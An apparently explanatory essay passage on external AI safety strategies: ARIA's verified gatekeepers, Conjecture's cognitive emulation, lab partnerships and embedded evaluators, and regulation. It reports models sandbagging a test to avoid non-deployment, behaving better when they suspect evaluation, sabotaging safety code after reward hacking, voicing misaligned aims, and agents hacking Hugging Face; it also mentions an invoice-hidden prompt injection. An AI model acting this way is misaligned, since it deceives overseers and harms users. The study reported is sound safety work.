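Dickson's argument is stronger for general-purpose AI, but Ammann's is stronger for engineered systems with well-understood behaviour. ARIA has moved into cybersecurity, where Dickson's objections are weakest. Software is already a system of symbols, so researchers can reason about it directly instead of relying on an uncertain model of it.

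### Precedents and results so far

ARIA's main precedent is HACMS, a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA. Its researchers built software with formally verified parts, including seL4, a small operating-system core. ARIA says these parts withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive.

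HACMS showed that verification can make real systems much more secure. But verification took a great deal of expert labour, which grew quickly with the size of the software. ARIA is betting that AI will remove that obstacle, and Anthropic's proofs suggest that it can, at least for particular security properties. However, Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware, which the proofs had assumed would work as designed.

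Safeguarded AI's results are modest so far. ARIA funded 22 theory projects, at universities and elsewhere, to produce a single definition of the languages for writing world models, specifications and proofs. Conjecture, the start-up behind cognitive emulation, also received an award under the programme.

ARIA's most prominently featured applications project is SAILS, which is led by the start-up HASH and studies supply chains for medicines. Its researchers interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of the supply chains, and identified promising uses for safeguarded AI. ARIA says they are working with industrial partners to build and test products. ARIA reports no cost savings or safety guarantees from a system in use, and no project appears to have shown a complete gatekeeper controlling real equipment. The existing applications projects will run to their planned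 end, and ARIA has considered extending a few of them.

The cybersecurity work has just begun. Dalrymple's first idea was a verified firewall for connections between power stations, water systems and air traffic control, many of which once used dedicated wires and now use the internet. ARIA invited proposals until July 2026 and had not announced the winners by early December. It now also accepts applications continuously from teams that want to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. These teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group will attack each finished system. This will test the proofs' assumptions as well as the code. Unlike the original plan for gatekeepers, this work could produce clear successes or failures before the programme ends in December 2027.

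## Conjecture's cognitive emulation

Conjecture, a London start-up, hoped to make the AI itself easier to understand, whereas ARIA wanted proof that an AI's output was safe before anyone used it. Conjecture proposed cognitive emulation (CoEm), which meant building AI from reasoning steps that people can follow, so that its makers would know in advance what it could and couldn't do.

Conjecture announced its launch in April 2022, with backing from technology investors including Nat Friedman, Andrej Karpathy and the brothers who founded Stripe. Most of its founders and early staff came from EleutherAI, a research group that built open-source language models. The company raised about $10 million that year, and its researchers began by studying how existing models work internally. The first ideas for CoEm came in late summer 2022. They followed many months of dead ends, according to Leahy's *2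 Years* (2024).

### Known limits instead of good values

In Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (February 2023), Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour propose building AI systems whose abilities have predictable limits. They consider this a far simpler problem than giving an AI the right values. Such a system would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". A human player can usually explain the plan behind a move, whereas a neural network that taught itself the game may win for reasons nobody can reconstruct.

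Leahy and Alfour use the word "Magic" for computation that works without anyone understanding how. Most modern machine learning counts as Magic, and so does much of human intuition. They accept that a useful system will need some Magic, but want its builders to use as little as possible and keep track of where it is. They take the programming language Rust as their example. Rust prevents certain memory errors by default, and programmers must mark code "unsafe" to bypass this protection, so reviewers know where to look.

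A cognitive emulation (CoEm) imitates human reasoning rather than the brain. A step could run on a neural network or ordinary code, provided it does what the human reasoning would do and has no hidden side effects. Leahy and Alfour contrast this with uploading a person's brain to a computer. People might trust an upload they couldn't read because it was a faithful copy of someone they trusted, whereas they would trust a CoEm because they understood it.

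Leahy and Alfour want to keep AI near human ability because laws and workplaces were designed for people with human limits. If an AI had the same limits, existing institutions could cope with it. As a test, they suggest that CoEms should be able to replace the people any safety scheme relies on without drastically changing how the scheme works. Developers whose system fails this test have probably built ordinary unaligned AI.

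Leahy and Alfour also say that people have a lot of experience building broadly beneficial and safe systems within the human range of ability. A reader disputed this, pointing out that companies run by people are racing to build dangerous AI. Leahy and Alfour write that the benefit comes from people being far more familiar with the conditions in which human thinking works tolerably well, and they don't claim that humans are inherently aligned. But a system can leave the human range without getting smarter. Ten thousand copies of a competent hacker, each working 50 times faster than a person, would be a new kind of threat. A useful limit would also have to cover speed and the number of copies, which the 2023 proposal doesn't discuss.

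CoEms would work for careful users who supervised them. One of their main uses would be to speed up research on aligning more powerful systems. Leahy and Alfour say that the design doesn't prevent misuse.

### One task, done two ways

Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) contrasts the approach with the usual practice of training one model to be as general and powerful as possible, then letting it act as an agent. Conjecture would instead build a library of small components, each for a specific task, use language models sparingly, and keep a person involved throughout.

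Suppose a company wants an AI to decide which invoices to pay. It could give one large model the invoice, the supplier's contract and access to the bank account. The model would pay or refuse, and could write an explanation, but the explanation might not describe what actually produced the decision. The company could also split the task into steps:

1. A language model copies the supplier's name, the items and the prices from the invoice into a form.
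2. Ordinary code checks that the prices add up and that the supplier is on an approved list.
3. A language model finds the contract clause that sets the price of each item, and quotes it.
4. Code checks that the quoted words really appear in the contract. A language model copies the agreed price from the clause, and code compares it with the invoice.
5. A language model judges whether the work described is the work the company ordered.
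6. If every check passes and the total is below $10,000, code makes the payment. Otherwise it sends the invoice to an employee.

An auditor who finds a wrong payment can now see which step failed. The company also knows some things the system can't do, such as pay an unapproved supplier or send anyone $50,000 in one payment. Those limits hold no matter how capable the language models are, because only the code in step 6 can move money.

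The process still contains Magic, though. Code can catch an invented clause in step 3 but not a real clause that applies to a different item. Nothing checks the judgement in step 5, the part of the job that most needs intelligence. A dishonest supplier might hide an instruction in the invoice that makes the model approve work nobody did. For a harder task, such as designing a drug, more of the work would resemble step 5, and splitting it up would reveal less about how the system reached its answer.

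Splitting a task into steps also gives it more places to fail. If each of 100 steps is right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, the whole run will be right only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). If checks catch nine in ten of the errors, and the system repeats any step that fails a check, about 0.1% of steps would go wrong unnoticed, and the whole run would be right about 90% of the time. This assumes that the second attempt is independent of the first, but a language model may well make the same mistake again.

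In *2 Years*, Leahy says Conjecture's methods avoid this problem. He says the company could make building blocks that work with "perfect accuracy" by combining language models with ordinary software and fine-tuning the models partly on artificial data. A CoEm might write worse poetry than GPT-4, he writes, but it would do ten simple tasks in order every time. He gives no test results. Perfect accuracy is plausible for steps that code can check completely, but much less plausible for a judgement like step 5.

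### From a safety proposal to developer tools

Conjecture needed to earn money while it worked on cognitive emulation. In early 2023 it released Verbalize, a transcription service. By February 2024 it had 20 staff and was working with its first business customers, whom Leahy did not name. He argued that safety helped sales because companies wanted software that followed instructions reliably.

Leahy and Alfour (2024) give the fullest account of the later plan in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*. They define cognitive software as the kind of task one could write on a sheet of paper and hand to an intern. They argue that developers of such software should be able to test its parts separately, which nobody can do with a neural network. They compare current AI development to a former Oracle employee's account of engineers running millions of tests after every small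 change to a database because nobody understood all of its code. In their view, AI developers are worse off because they have no readable code.

The roadmap had five overlapping phases, and cognitive emulation came last.

| Phase | Aim | Progress by December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Infrastructure | Make AI programs easy to write and run | Tactics, an online platform, open to users |
| 2. Language | Design a programming language around AI models | CTAC, an early proof of concept |
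| 3. Breadth | Combine many small programs without losing track of them | Some debugging tools, for internal use only |
| 4. Depth | Teach a model new things and know what it has learned | Research on fine-tuning existing models |
| 5. Cognitive emulation | Write programs that solve problems as people do | "A fair amount of work", with few details |

Tactics mostly made it more convenient to use other companies' models. One example uses a single line of code to prompt a language model for a random fluffy mammal. CTAC was more original. Leahy and Alfour took ideas from software for writing mathematical proofs, in which a "try" command undoes all the effects of a step that fails. They also wanted commands that would make a program review its own recent actions, or pause until a person had looked at them.

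Leahy and Alfour took their inspiration for the third phase from Voyager, a research system that used GPT-4 to play Minecraft. GPT-4 wrote short programs, called skills, instead of controlling the game directly. New skills could call earlier ones, so the system became more capable while the model stayed the same. People can read these programs, and could review them before, during or after a run. But Voyager's library of skills soon became untidy. It contained a sensible program for crafting a chest, but also a second version of one for mining exactly five pieces of coal. Leahy and Alfour note that a similar system with free use of a computer would, by default, have no limit on what it might learn. Phase three had to keep such a library manageable, because someone who had read each of 5,000 skills might still not foresee what they could do in combination.

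The fourth phase dealt with the opacity inside the steps. Leahy and Alfour imagined an "Empty Language Model", trained first on patterns of language and reasoning but not on facts. Developers would then add facts one at a time, checking after each what the model had learned and how it generalised. A model for writing code, for example, needn't learn human psychology from programmers' comments. This might have let developers identify what knowledge a component lacked, as the original proposal required. Conjecture couldn't afford to build such a model, so it fine-tuned existing ones whose contents nobody fully understood. Its products could limit what a language model was allowed to do, but they didn't make the model any less opaque.

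Conjecture also received an early-stage award from ARIA in 2025. ARIA (2025) offered planning grants to teams of one or two full-time staff in the first phase of its machine-learning competition, which it later cancelled. Such a grant wouldn't have paid for a working CoEm. Conjecture does not appear to have published any results from its ARIA work.

### Secrecy, investors and lost performance

The most common complaint about cognitive emulation was that nobody outside Conjecture could judge it. Leahy and Alfour withheld most technical details because other developers were racing to build more powerful AI and might have used them. One reader of *Cognitive Emulation* disliked the post because it lacked the detail needed to tell whether the idea was viable. In June 2023, two anonymous critics who had written a long assessment of Conjecture made the same point. They thought the project was extremely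 ambitious, doubted that it was tractable, and suggested showing the details to a few trusted researchers.

Conjecture's executives called the assessment a "hit piece" and declined to answer it line by line. They agreed that the company's research output had been weak, and had already said so in public. But they complained that the critics hadn't engaged with the company's current direction. The critics replied that there was little public information to engage with. Eighteen months later, the roadmap still left the explanation of human cognition, and how to achieve it, for "another day".

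One of the main benefits of building outside the labs is showing them that a safer design is possible, and a secret design can't do that. Secrecy is reasonable if a method would help others build dangerous systems, but Conjecture could have published success rates and costs on a standard set of tasks, alongside those of an ordinary model, without explaining how its system worked.

The critics also worried about Conjecture's funding. They said it had largely failed to raise a second round from funders who cared about AI safety, and had turned more towards venture capital. They predicted that if Conjecture found a profitable product, a rival could copy it using a stronger model. Conjecture would then have to train a frontier model of its own or buy access to one from a lab, which would help to pay for the race it opposed. One reader objected that the critics had no evidence about what the investors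 wanted. This reader had heard from people at Conjecture that the investors understood its mission. Tactics did run on models from outside providers, although it was probably too small a customer to affect the race.

In their reply, Conjecture's executives said they believed that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were building superintelligence because they wanted to, not because investors and markets were forcing them. Bengio puts much more weight on competition in his case for building outside the labs. If Conjecture was right, a working alternative would be less likely to change the labs' plans, because they wouldn't be looking for a way to avoid building superintelligence.

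Leahy and Alfour acknowledged that CoEm would reduce performance and described it as a slower path to general AI. They compared it to the chess program Deep Blue, and the alternative approach to AlphaZero. Deep Blue needed a great deal of specialised human work and was far weaker than AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself. One commenter was more hopeful, recalling that a rival project to sequence the human genome started about seven years late with a different technology and finished at about the same time. But that rival was faster because its technology was better, whereas CoEm deliberately gave up the technique that had made AI improve so quickly.

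The alignment tax has probably grown since then. In 2023, a system that could reliably carry out ten instructions in order had an obvious advantage over a chatbot that lost track. By late 2026, frontier agents could finish tasks that take a person about a week, so reliability on short tasks was less of an advantage. Better models could also have helped Conjecture by writing and testing the small programs it needed, but people would still have had to review those programs at human speed.

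### Leahy's move to ControlAI

Leahy led Conjecture until 2026. In March he announced that the project was ending. He was joining ControlAI, which he had advised and had worked with in 2023 on a campaign to pause the development of general AI.

It is less clear what remains of the company. The latest articles listed on Conjecture's website are from December 2024, and two of them teach readers to make simple games and web apps with Tactics. In June 2026, three months after Leahy's announcement, its home page, *Redefining AI Safety*, still described cognitive emulation as work in progress and invited job applicants to express interest. Conjecture may have stopped updating the site.

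Nobody outside Conjecture can say whether the full design would have worked, because the company published no test comparing a CoEm with an ordinary model and never built the Empty Language Model, which might have made each step less opaque. Leahy's departure isn't evidence that the design failed. A start-up can close for lack of money or customers, or because its founder decides that something else is more urgent.

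Leahy was also interested in a political solution years before the closure. In their 2023 reply to the critics, Conjecture's executives wrote that the best way to slow the race was to push for a ban on developing superintelligence. The 2024 roadmap assumes that humanity will choose not to go straight to superintelligence, and refers readers to a separate policy plan for achieving this. Leahy could therefore have still believed in cognitive emulation but concluded that it needed a ban first.

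## The case for changing what frontier labs do

Leahy turned to campaigning for a ban, but many other outside researchers try to improve the labs' models because they expect the most dangerous systems to come from the labs. If they are right, a modest improvement to Claude or GPT could prevent more harm than a much safer system that few people use.

### Why a small change at a lab could matter more

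The labs use their newest models internally before releasing them to customers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) warns that some of the most severe risks of losing control may arise during this internal use. A misaligned model might start running without authorisation inside the company, or tamper with the training of its successor. A hospital's switch to Scientist AI would not prevent either, because both would happen inside the lab.

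Suppose, for illustration, that the labs' internal agents account for 50% of the total risk from AI, their released products for 45%, and everyone else's systems for 5%. If risk is proportional to use, a perfectly safe alternative that won 2% of the labs' customers would remove 0.9% of the total. A training method that made all the labs' models 3% less likely to cause a disaster would remove 2.85%, about three times as much. This advantage disappears if the method only improves the models' test scores.

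Working with a lab also lets outsiders test their ideas on frontier models instead of guessing, as LawZero will have to, whether results from small models carry over.

### Research that labs have put to use

Apollo Research and OpenAI ran one of the most direct tests of whether a partnership between an outside group and a lab can make a frontier model safer. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) describes their attempt to reduce covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information from the people a model works for. In one evaluation, OpenAI's o3 deliberately gave wrong answers on a chemistry exam after reading that a model that did too well would not be deployed.

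The training worked roughly as follows.

1. The researchers wrote a short list of principles, which forbade covert actions and told the model to raise conflicts with people openly.
2. A model carried out tasks with the principles in front of it and reasoned about how they applied. The researchers kept the good examples.
3. They trained o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, to reason in this way without seeing the principles.
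4. They then used reinforcement learning, with a second model that could see the principles grading the answers.

The researchers tested both models on 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks and covered more than 180 situations. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

That is about a thirtyfold reduction, but part of it may have come from the models learning to behave well when they suspect a test. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and when the researchers altered the reasoning to make them less aware of this, covert actions became more common. The training also largely stopped models from pursuing a secret goal that the researchers had trained into them earlier, but further probing still found misbehaviour. The study did not cover a model that already had its own hidden aims and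 was trying to protect them from training.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that its later work with OpenAI gave more reason for caution, showing that as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what a grader rewards over what the user asks for. This is close to the mechanism that Bengio blames for unwanted goals. Some of the best evidence for his diagnosis therefore comes from outsiders who cooperated with a lab, and they could hardly have obtained it without access to OpenAI's training.

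Outside researchers can also study a lab's models without being invited. Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's ordinary fine-tuning service for the main experiment in *Emergent Misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplies insecure code without mentioning the flaw. The model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code, such as by saying that AI should enslave humanity. It gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight selected questions, while the original GPT-4o never did. The wider misbehaviour did not appear in a model trained on examples where users said they needed the insecure code for a computer security class.

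Both leading labs followed this up within the year. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) identified a pattern of activity inside the altered models that was associated with disreputable characters in the training text. Turning the pattern up or down made a model more or less misaligned. A few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behaviour.

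Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the same thing could happen by accident. The researchers told a model how to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real Anthropic tasks where cheating was possible. Once it had learned to cheat, it also tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12% of trials. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. This fix resembles Betley and colleagues' computer-class example, and Anthropic said it had begun using the fix to train Claude.

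An outside finding had thus helped change how a frontier lab trains its models, within about nine months and with few resources from the outsiders. The change was also easy to accept. It adds only a few sentences to the training instructions, so its alignment tax is close to zero, and Anthropic can go on rewarding the model for results, which Bengio considers part of the problem. The case is good evidence that labs adopt improvements with a low alignment tax, but it doesn't show that they would adopt one with a high tax.

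### From scaling policies to desks inside the labs

Since 2023, when it was called ARC Evals, METR has been trying to change how labs make decisions. Its plan for strengthening safeguards as models get more dangerous became known as a responsible scaling policy. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023 and thanked METR's staff for their help, especially with tests of whether a model could operate on its own. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within a year.

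Someone then had to check whether the companies' tests and safeguards were good enough. For several years, the labs mostly let outsiders examine a model shortly before its release, under strict terms. Contract excerpts in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) show that OpenAI required assessors to get written approval before publishing anything and treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential.

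Outsiders could still influence what a lab does. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, it fine-tuned a copy to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. METR and other reviewers examined the method and recommended changes. OpenAI adopted some of them and published its reasons for rejecting the rest.

METR's reviews became more critical as its access improved. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but criticized the evidence. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey whose questions were too coarse, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on this evidence alone, and that it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Such a correction makes a company's reasoning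 more honest but doesn't change the model.

Other reviews were more useful in practice. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and found several new vulnerabilities, which Anthropic could then repair. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning.

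### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. METR published its investigation on 26 August, so the public did not have to rely on OpenAI's account alone, but the investigation came only after the attack.

Apollo Research argues that no test of a finished model could have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Such a test also can't show whether a company's monitors cover everywhere it runs a model, or how its staff respond to a warning. And a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, as o3 seems to have done. Apollo concludes that evaluators need to work inside the companies, with the same access as employees.

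METR had pointed out in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before release, but the labs offered this kind of access only after the attack. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised a team of outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and gave METR as an example. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on 12 September. The evaluators' arguments alone hadn't been enough, but when the labs needed outside evaluators, METR and Apollo had staff who could do the work and had already worked out the case for it.

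### What the assessors may see and publish

Anthropic was the first to carry out its promise. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff have desks and equipment in the company's offices. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto what they publish but can require some redactions.

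A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements that give METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire narrower access. The table compares the three arrangements whose published terms are clearest.

| Assessor and lab | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with access similar to an employee's | Anthropic has no veto but can redact non-public information. METR can say whether this affected its findings |
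| Apollo at OpenAI | Six staff for four months. Selected models, training records and monitoring systems, and approved employees | Two reports. OpenAI can request redaction of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks. A handful of models, with their raw reasoning, and selected alignment tests | One report. OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |

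Apollo will examine four claims at OpenAI: that training did not reward models for undermining their developers' controls, that demanding tests don't provoke such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within it. These are good questions, and outsiders could not have investigated them properly a year earlier.

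Even so, the terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

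It is also harder for Apollo to publish what employees say than what documents show. Apollo can report something from a conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to create it, but concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

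The broader access that Anthropic gave METR did not solve the problem of secrecy. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on computing, staffing and test results. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

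METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. That concern is fair, and a safety-minded evaluator might share it. But the redactions leave readers to trust METR's judgement on the points they would most want to check.

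METR used its freedom to disagree in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR accepted that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold the company had set as an early warning. An evaluator that existed only to reassure the public would probably not have published that.

### Whether an invited evaluator can be a check

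Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor, while METR has only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. METR also has too few staff to watch such a large company. It acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

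This is a strong reason not to call METR a regulator, but a weaker reason to deny it access to the companies. Before 2026, most of what the public knew was what the companies chose to report, and METR's access should be judged against that. Close ties may also help METR's staff understand what they see, though they make it harder for outsiders to know how much to trust a favourable finding.

Money could become a bigger problem than friendship. METR refuses payment from AI companies, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI for its pilot, but Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic itself says that pooled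 or government funding would be better. An evaluator with that much business at stake has a reason not to upset its client, and it may become much larger than the nonprofits that refuse payment.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, has a different worry. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that the science is too young for anyone to "audit" safety. An accountant can check a company's books against settled rules, but there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. Companies report good scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught their models to do well on those tests. She would rather the companies published their evidence so that many researchers could argue about what it means. On this view, Anthropic's redactions matter more than how many METR staff it hosts.

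An evaluator may also find a fault but be unable to confirm that the company has fixed it. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which were meant to stop ordinary users from launching cyberattacks. Its experts found a way around all of them in six hours. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version before release. The institute had probably made the model safer, but it could not say whether the model was safe enough, and OpenAI had no obligation to wait for an answer.

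### Anthropic's training delay

The most a persuader can hope for is that a lab slows down somewhat, and Anthropic has now done so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, because it had decided that the model needed better security and alignment than it could provide at the time. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

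In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), RogerDearnaley notes that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. That may matter more than the delay, since the new assignments can continue after January.

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, was less impressed. Its response, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), estimates that the six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay. When one company delays one training run, capabilities should be expected to slip by much less than the run does, because the company's smaller experiments continue and its competitors keep going.

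The estimate measures only the time gained. Amodei said the delay was meant to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) and improve its alignment. If the extra work prevented a theft, the delay would have been worth far more than three days. Nobody outside Anthropic can yet say whether the new model will be better protected or better aligned, though METR's team may be able to find out.

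Lifland also disagrees with Amodei about how much delay is needed. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and therefore an agreement with China, whereas Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. So critics have not changed Amodei's mind about whether to build these systems, even if they helped to change the schedule.

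It is hard to tell how much credit outsiders deserve for the schedule. Amodei writes that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic acted on its own initiative. The decision did follow the Hugging Face attack, Coxon's resignation and months of public alarm. METR also published its finding about the early warning threshold in November, when the training run had been due to start. But many lab employees wanted more caution too, as their July letter on the pace of development showed. Anthropic may also have expected new laws and wanted to show restraint before legislators demanded it.

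Outsiders have a better claim to credit for the embedded assessors than for the training delay. Amodei's promise relied on an organisation that METR's staff had spent years building, and on a form of access that evaluators had publicly requested. For the delay, the record supports at most the claim that outside pressure made an existing inclination easier to act on.

### What labs can take back

An assessor inside a lab depends on employees who are willing to talk. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had done it. The three accused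 OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Balesni had been one of the lead researchers on the anti-scheming study, so the case involves the small group of people who had made cooperation between OpenAI and outsiders work. Outsiders can't tell which account is right without the internal records. Companies need rules about confidential information, and an employee with good motives can still break them. But the effect on other staff doesn't depend on who is right. The three researchers wrote that they feared communications about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement about safety. An employee who has read about the case and knows that Apollo must report unapproved contacts to OpenAI has good reason to keep quiet.

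Labs can also rewrite their own policies. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. *Time* reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped the central promise of its 2023 policy, to stop training more capable models if it could not have adequate safeguards ready in time. The company argued that stopping would not help if its competitors carried on.

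Under its new policy, Anthropic also committed to publishing regular risk reports, including the ones that METR has criticised. Outsiders therefore learned more about the dangers just as the company became less bound to act on them. Supporters of the influence route can reply that the 2023 promise did some good while it lasted, because Anthropic had to prepare tests and safeguards that it might otherwise have put off. But the promise did not hold once it became hard to keep, which is when a promise to stop matters most.

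Critics of cooperation also fear that it makes the labs look safer than they are. A customer or legislator who hears that METR works inside Anthropic may assume that METR has approved its models, and METR can't control what people infer. Gyges goes further, arguing that presenting METR as a meaningful check looks like an attempt to avoid real oversight. An evaluator that wants to keep working with the labs also has a reason to soften its criticism, and METR acknowledges that its relationships with the companies influenced how it ran its assessment in early 2026.

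The best protection is to publish the limits on an assessment along with its findings. METR did this when it reported how much Anthropic had redacted. Transluce will list the access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions. An independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version. These reporting rights don't let an assessor stop a dangerous project, but they make it harder for a lab to present a restricted inspection as proof of safety.

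Benton left Anthropic to check on the labs from outside rather than to build a competitor. He thinks political will for restraint is unlikely while nobody outside the labs can see what they are doing. He writes that a lab could currently lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. He doesn't consider Anthropic an exception, and thinks it was partly luck that the company had not had an incident as bad as the one at Hugging Face.

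He hopes METR can show that independent checks are possible, and so change companies' incentives. He also wants the public to demand stricter reporting of accidents and near-misses, and safety policies that meet a minimum standard. METR can design such checks and try them out at a lab that agrees, but it can't force a lab to accept them.

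## The case for working through regulators and the public

The main argument for taking an alignment agenda to regulators and the public is that governments can force labs to accept checks that an evaluator can only offer, and that a law applies to every lab in its territory. A company that takes more care therefore doesn't lose ground to its rivals. This addresses the reason lab staff often give for racing, which is that a less careful company would otherwise win.

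### Why each lab races unless a rule binds both

Suppose labs A and B each decide whether to race or to slow down for safety work. The table gives invented payoffs, with A's first. Each payoff combines a lab's profit with its own share of the harm if something goes badly wrong.

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by being careful. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by being careful. So A races whatever B does, B reasons the same way, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 3. A promise from B doesn't help, because A gains by racing against a careful rival.

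Suppose a law fines any company that races. Racing always gains a company one point, so the company will choose care if the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught is more than one point. If inspectors catch one violation in four, the fine has to be more than four points. Reporting duties and inspections therefore matter as much as the size of the fine.

Lab employees described a similar problem in their July 2026 letter. Information Age's *Superhuman AI agents are actively stealing your data* quotes their warning that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that the signatories he had spoken to wanted the option of a pause, with support from a third party when the time came, rather than a pause itself.

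The table assumes that both labs would rather be careful together than race together. If Conjecture was right that the labs build superintelligence because they want to, a fine could still work, but the labs would fight the law instead of asking for it. Real labs also have more than two choices, and Anthropic delayed a training run without any law, though only by about six weeks. The table's biggest gap is that it leaves out a third company beyond the law's reach, such as a lab training a model in California under a British law or in Beijing under an American one.

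### From voluntary policies to legal duties

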